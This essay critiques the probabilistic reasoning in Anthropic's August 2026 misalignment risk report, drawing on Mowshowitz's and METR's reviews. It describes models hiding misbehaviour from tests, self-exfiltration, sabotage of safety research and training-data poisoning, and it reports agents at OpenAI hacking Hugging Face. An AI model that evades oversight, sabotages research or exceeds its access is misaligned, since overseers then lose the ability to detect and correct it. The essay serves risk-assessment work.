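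Researchers could also test the judgement of soundness by giving many assessors the same argument, varying the strength of one subclaim from copy to copy, and recording which copies each assessor rejects as unsound. If some assessors reject a subclaim at 90% and others accept one at 60%, a calculated confidence of 97% will mean different things depending on who approved the argument.

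## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: verbal probabilities joined into a conclusion

Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas need numbers, but AI companies mostly describe the risks of their own systems in words such as "unlikely" and "low". One of the most detailed examples is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). In one section, Anthropic argues that there is little risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe. It calls a model misaligned if its internal processing includes something, other than an honest mistake, that could influence its behavior and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

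Anthropic has rated this risk several times. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it very low but not fully negligible.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
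| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its detailed argument probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar correction to allow for the chance that a safety argument is wrong.

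The ratings show the order of the risks but not their size. In April the risk rose, but its rating stayed "very low". If the boundary between "very low" and "low" were 0.1%, the risk could grow ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%, without changing the rating, yet a further rise to 0.11% would change it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the terms have no strict definition. He would call the current risk at least "low" and perhaps "medium".

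### How the eight claims fit together

Anthropic makes eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on their behaviour.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
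5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from the kind in claim 3.
7. The list of ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low.

Anthropic adds up the expected harm from three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent. Misalignment is pervasive if it affects such a wide range of situations that it should show up in training or testing. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic gives no numbers, so the next table uses invented ones. Harm is measured in catastrophes, so 0.5% means a 1 in 200 chance of one.

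| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists, before safeguards | Share not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.5% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 2% | 20% | 40% | 0.16% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 10% | 3% | 20% | 0.06% |
| Total | | | | 0.32% |

The sum is exact if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The last factor is the easiest to misjudge because it is a share of harm, not of incidents. Suppose ten kinds of incident are equally likely, and nine would do 1 unit of harm each while the tenth would do 91. Safeguards that stop only the first nine prevent 90% of incidents but only 9% of the harm.

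Mowshowitz rejects claim 6, arguing that pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped every test, so safeguards will probably miss it too. If 95% of the harm got past the safeguards instead of 40%, the figure in the second row would rise from 0.16% to 0.38%.

Mowshowitz also doubts that pervasive and context-dependent misalignment are distinct. A model might behave badly whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such misalignment counts as context-dependent, even though the context would include most of the model's ordinary work. The total still includes this danger under claim 4, but Anthropic is less confident in that claim than in claim 3.

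The overall risk must also include the risks in claims 7 and 8, which the table leaves out. If unlisted routes to catastrophe add 0.1% and deliberate engineering adds 0.5%, the total is 0.92%. The total cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so the overall risk cannot be "very low" if the risk from deliberate engineering is "low", as Mowshowitz also noticed. Anthropic's "very low" can therefore describe only the risks in the table. Given claim 8, the overall rating would have had to be at least "low" even without the recent incidents.

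### What readers take the words to mean

Research on intelligence reports and climate science shows how differently people interpret such words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then the group's deputy head, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a probability of about 65%. His colleagues had all approved the wording, but when he asked them what probability they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

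The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" as at most 33%, and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities these words conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when people could consult the definitions. Printing the numbers next to the words brought the answers closer to the intended meaning.

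When an argument combines several such words, small differences in how people read them can produce large differences in the conclusion.

### Four supports for "very unlikely"

Claim 3 says that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons, none of which it considers strong enough alone:

- Earlier models trained in similar ways did not have it, so it is unlikely.
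- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the results were not subtle, so it is somewhat unlikely that such misalignment has gone unnoticed.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- Tests of the models' behaviour did not find it, so it is unlikely.

Independent pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them could alone. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. The right way to combine the four probabilities is to ask how far each reason moves a reader who starts undecided, at 50%. Multiplying them, which gives 0.5%, is wrong because all four are probabilities of the same event.

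For that reader, the odds that the misalignment exists start at 1 to 1. A reason that lowers the probability to 20% changes them to 1 to 4, and one that lowers it to 35% changes them to 7 to 13. If the reasons are independent evidence, the reader can multiply the odds:

1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 × 1/4 = 0.018

The final probability is about 1.8%, which is "very unlikely" by the IPCC's definition. The next table repeats the calculation for readers who understand the words differently.

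| Reader | "Unlikely" | "Somewhat unlikely" | Probability after all four reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words strongly | 10% | 25% | 0.14% |
| Takes them as above | 20% | 35% | 1.8% |
| Takes them weakly | 33% | 45% | 14% |

The highest result is a hundred times the lowest and too high to be called "very unlikely", even though all three readers could accept every sentence of Anthropic's argument.

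The result also depends on the starting probability. Suppose Anthropic already thought there was a 35% chance of this misalignment before considering any of the four reasons. The two reasons that leave it at 35% then add no evidence, and the other two together lower it only to about 10%. If all four reasons rest on the same observations, the probability may be no lower than the 20% that the best reason gives alone. Anthropic therefore needs to say what each reason adds to the others, as well as how unlikely misalignment seems given each one.

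The reasons overlap somewhat, since the first and fourth both assume that Anthropic would have noticed the misalignment. Recent events can also weaken more than one of them. Anthropic became less confident in the second reason after AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because nobody had intended that misbehaviour.

### Four steps to "likely"

Claim 5 has four parts, which cover separate cases. Claim 5.1 concerns reversible harm from models that work inside Anthropic, except for the harm they could do by quietly putting less effort into safety research. It has four steps:

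1. A model that tries to do such harm is likely to try many times.
2. If it does, many of the attempts are likely to happen where Anthropic is watching.
3. If they do, Anthropic is likely to detect at least one.
4. If it detects one, it is likely to prevent the catastrophe.

Here the chain rule applies, so the conclusion is weaker than the steps unless something else supports it.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all four |
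|---|---|
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |

Four steps that each only just meet the IPCC's threshold for "likely" (66%) have a joint probability of about 19%. For the conclusion to be "likely", each step needs a probability of just over 90%, which the IPCC calls "very likely".

This is a lower limit, because Anthropic might prevent a catastrophe even if a step fails. For example, it might notice a model that tried only once. If each step has a probability of 80%, and there is a 40% chance of prevention when at least one step fails, the total probability of prevention is 41% plus 40% of the remaining 59%, or about 65%. That is close to "likely", but more than a third of it comes from cases where at least one step fails.

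The third step can be very strong if the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of ten is 97%. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can hide every attempt, the figure falls to 87%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 90%.

Mowshowitz also doubts the third step because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour, so it might see a dangerous attempt without recognising that it is different. The fourth step therefore follows from the third only if detecting an attempt includes recognising that it is dangerous.

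### One claim beneath the others

A model that can hide every attempt has the covert capabilities that Anthropic calls unlikely in claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if claim 1 does. Its confidence that known misalignment is fairly harmless, that there is no pervasive misalignment and that it would detect harmful acts depends partly on not having seen anything worse. That is good evidence only if anything worse would have left visible signs.

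Suppose there is a 10% chance that claim 1 is false, and that in this case the four reasons for claim 3 are worthless and the reader is back at 50%. The probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is then:

(0.9 × 1.8%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 6.6%

This is almost four times the original 1.8%, though still "very unlikely" by the IPCC's definition. If there is a 20% chance that claim 1 is false, the probability rises to about 11%, and claim 3 no longer holds. More evidence of the same kind would hardly help, because even if the four reasons reduced the 1.8% to zero, the 10% chance of covert capabilities would leave the probability at 5%.

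The 10% also has to be the reader's estimate after seeing the reassuring evidence. Suppose instead that 10% was the estimate beforehand, that covert capabilities are equally likely in aligned and misaligned models, and that aligned models always look reassuring. Misaligned models that cannot hide would usually have been caught, so the evidence raises the chance of covert capabilities from 10% to 18%. The probability of pervasive misalignment is then just over 10%. A second clean report from software tools that shared a settings file had a similar effect.

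If claim 1 is false, unknown pervasive misalignment is more likely and safeguards will miss more of the harm, so two factors in Anthropic's sum increase together. In the earlier table, unknown pervasive misalignment had a probability of 2%, and safeguards failed to prevent 40% of the harm. Suppose these figures become 50% and 95% if claim 1 is false, while the harm before safeguards stays at 20%.

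| Calculation | Expected harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 is certainly true | 0.16% |
| 10% chance that it is false, averaging each factor before multiplying | 0.62% |
| 10% chance that it is false, multiplying within each case before averaging | 1.09% |

The last figure is right. Adjusting each factor separately for the possibility of covert capabilities, and then multiplying, underestimates the harm by more than 40%. Anthropic could avoid this error by calculating the risk twice, once assuming claim 1 is true and once assuming it is false.

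Anthropic's evidence for claim 1 is that models perform poorly in tests of skills such as reasoning without leaving visible signs of it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in these tests. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument. The tests are still evidence, since a model has to be quite capable to hide an ability consistently, but they would be stronger evidence if models could not tell when they were being tested.

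### Whether eight pathways are enough

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe. The report lists eight pathways, which form four pairs. A model could undermine safety research, either by holding back effort or through targeted sabotage. It could help future misaligned models by planting weaknesses in code or by corrupting their training data. It could escape control by copying itself elsewhere or by running unnoticed within the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

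Anthropic's main evidence that the list is sufficient is that it tried hard to think of other dangers. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but not sufficient, and compares it to a set of exam questions. Success against eight known dangers is weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a ninth, because their designers had those eight in mind. The list would be more like an exam if somebody else had chosen the eight dangers after the safeguards were designed.

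He also thinks the pathways focus too much on intentional harm. In his view, most of the damage in the recent incidents at OpenAI, including damage to the company's training process, was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do. An argument that no model intends to sabotage safety research does not rule out accidental damage to that research.

According to Mowshowitz, the report also often identifies the clearest form of a danger, explains why that form is unlikely, and concludes that the danger is unlikely. This reasoning is weaker when other forms account for more of the danger's probability. If the clearest form accounts for 60% of it, ruling that form out completely still leaves the other 40%.

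Anthropic could estimate how many pathways its list omits by asking a second team to write a list without seeing the first. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and checking how many of a later catch are marked. If the first team lists 8 pathways and the second lists 10, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 5, or 16. The teams have named 13 between them, so about three are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious pathways. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing pathways are, but it is better evidence of completeness than one team's belief that it has finished.

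### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot in October 2025. It often accepts a report's conclusion but criticises the argument for it.

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also found several subclaims weak and in need of more analysis and experiments. METR worried that the model might have behaved better in the tests because it recognised them, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

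This experience was not part of the argument METR was reviewing, and its value as evidence depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause a visible incident. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a 30% chance that such a model would cause a visible incident within those weeks. An uneventful period then lowers the 2% only to 1.4%. The drop would be even smaller if a dangerous model were likely to wait for a better opportunity.

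METR was more critical of another section of Anthropic's February report, about the danger that AI could automate research and make progress too fast to control. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating of "very low", though the rating could still be correct.

In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the August report's argument about misalignment. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the reasoning better than the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up their verdict by saying that they question the method but affirm that the risk is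 low.

Anthropic had the right to block the October review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say that they changed none of their conclusions. A favourable review is just as convincing under this arrangement if the reviewers would have written the same thing without it. If METR softened its judgements to get its reviews published, the favourable ones would be weaker evidence. Anthropic's power to block a review also makes the absence of a published one hard to interpret.

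METR had much more access to private data for its November review of the August section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. The overall rating doesn't show this disagreement, which matters more for deciding what to do next.

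### Safety cases or risk reports

A risk report can reach any conclusion, including that the danger is high, whereas a safety case must argue that the system is acceptably safe. Risk reports are therefore less vulnerable to Leveson's objection that people who have to argue for safety will look for evidence of it.

Other developers have come closer to the fixed kind. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, set out a safety case based on tests of whether a model can get around oversight and understand its own situation. They argue that a model that cannot do these things is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming against its developers. Their argument rests almost entirely on a claim much like Anthropic's claim 1, so it is easier to check than Anthropic's eight claims but has less support if the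 tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them, so the argument for safety depends on measuring the abilities correctly and on the safeguards working.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that if very powerful AI arrives soon, companies will probably fail to make a rigorous case that the risk is very low and continue development anyway. If he is right, demanding safety cases may lead companies to write weak arguments for a conclusion they have already chosen, while a risk report at least lets them admit that the risk is high.

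The August report gives this view some support. Anthropic raised its rating, and Mowshowitz credits it with disclosing alarming information that it could have withheld. The openness also let him see how weak the arguments were. He assumed they were the best Anthropic could find, had expected better, and became slightly less confident that the risk was low.

The weakness of an open-ended report is that its conclusions don't require the company to act. A company that cannot complete a safety case has failed to meet a standard, but it can change a risk estimate from "very low" to "low" without failing one. Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that Anthropic's current safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

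A company could keep the open-ended report and still commit itself in advance by defining each rating as a range of probabilities and announcing what it would do at each rating. For example, if "low" meant between 0.1% and 1%, and an estimate above 1% required the company to stop using a model internally, reviewers would know which numbers to dispute. But the company would also have a stronger reason to keep its estimate below 1%, so someone outside the company would need to check it.
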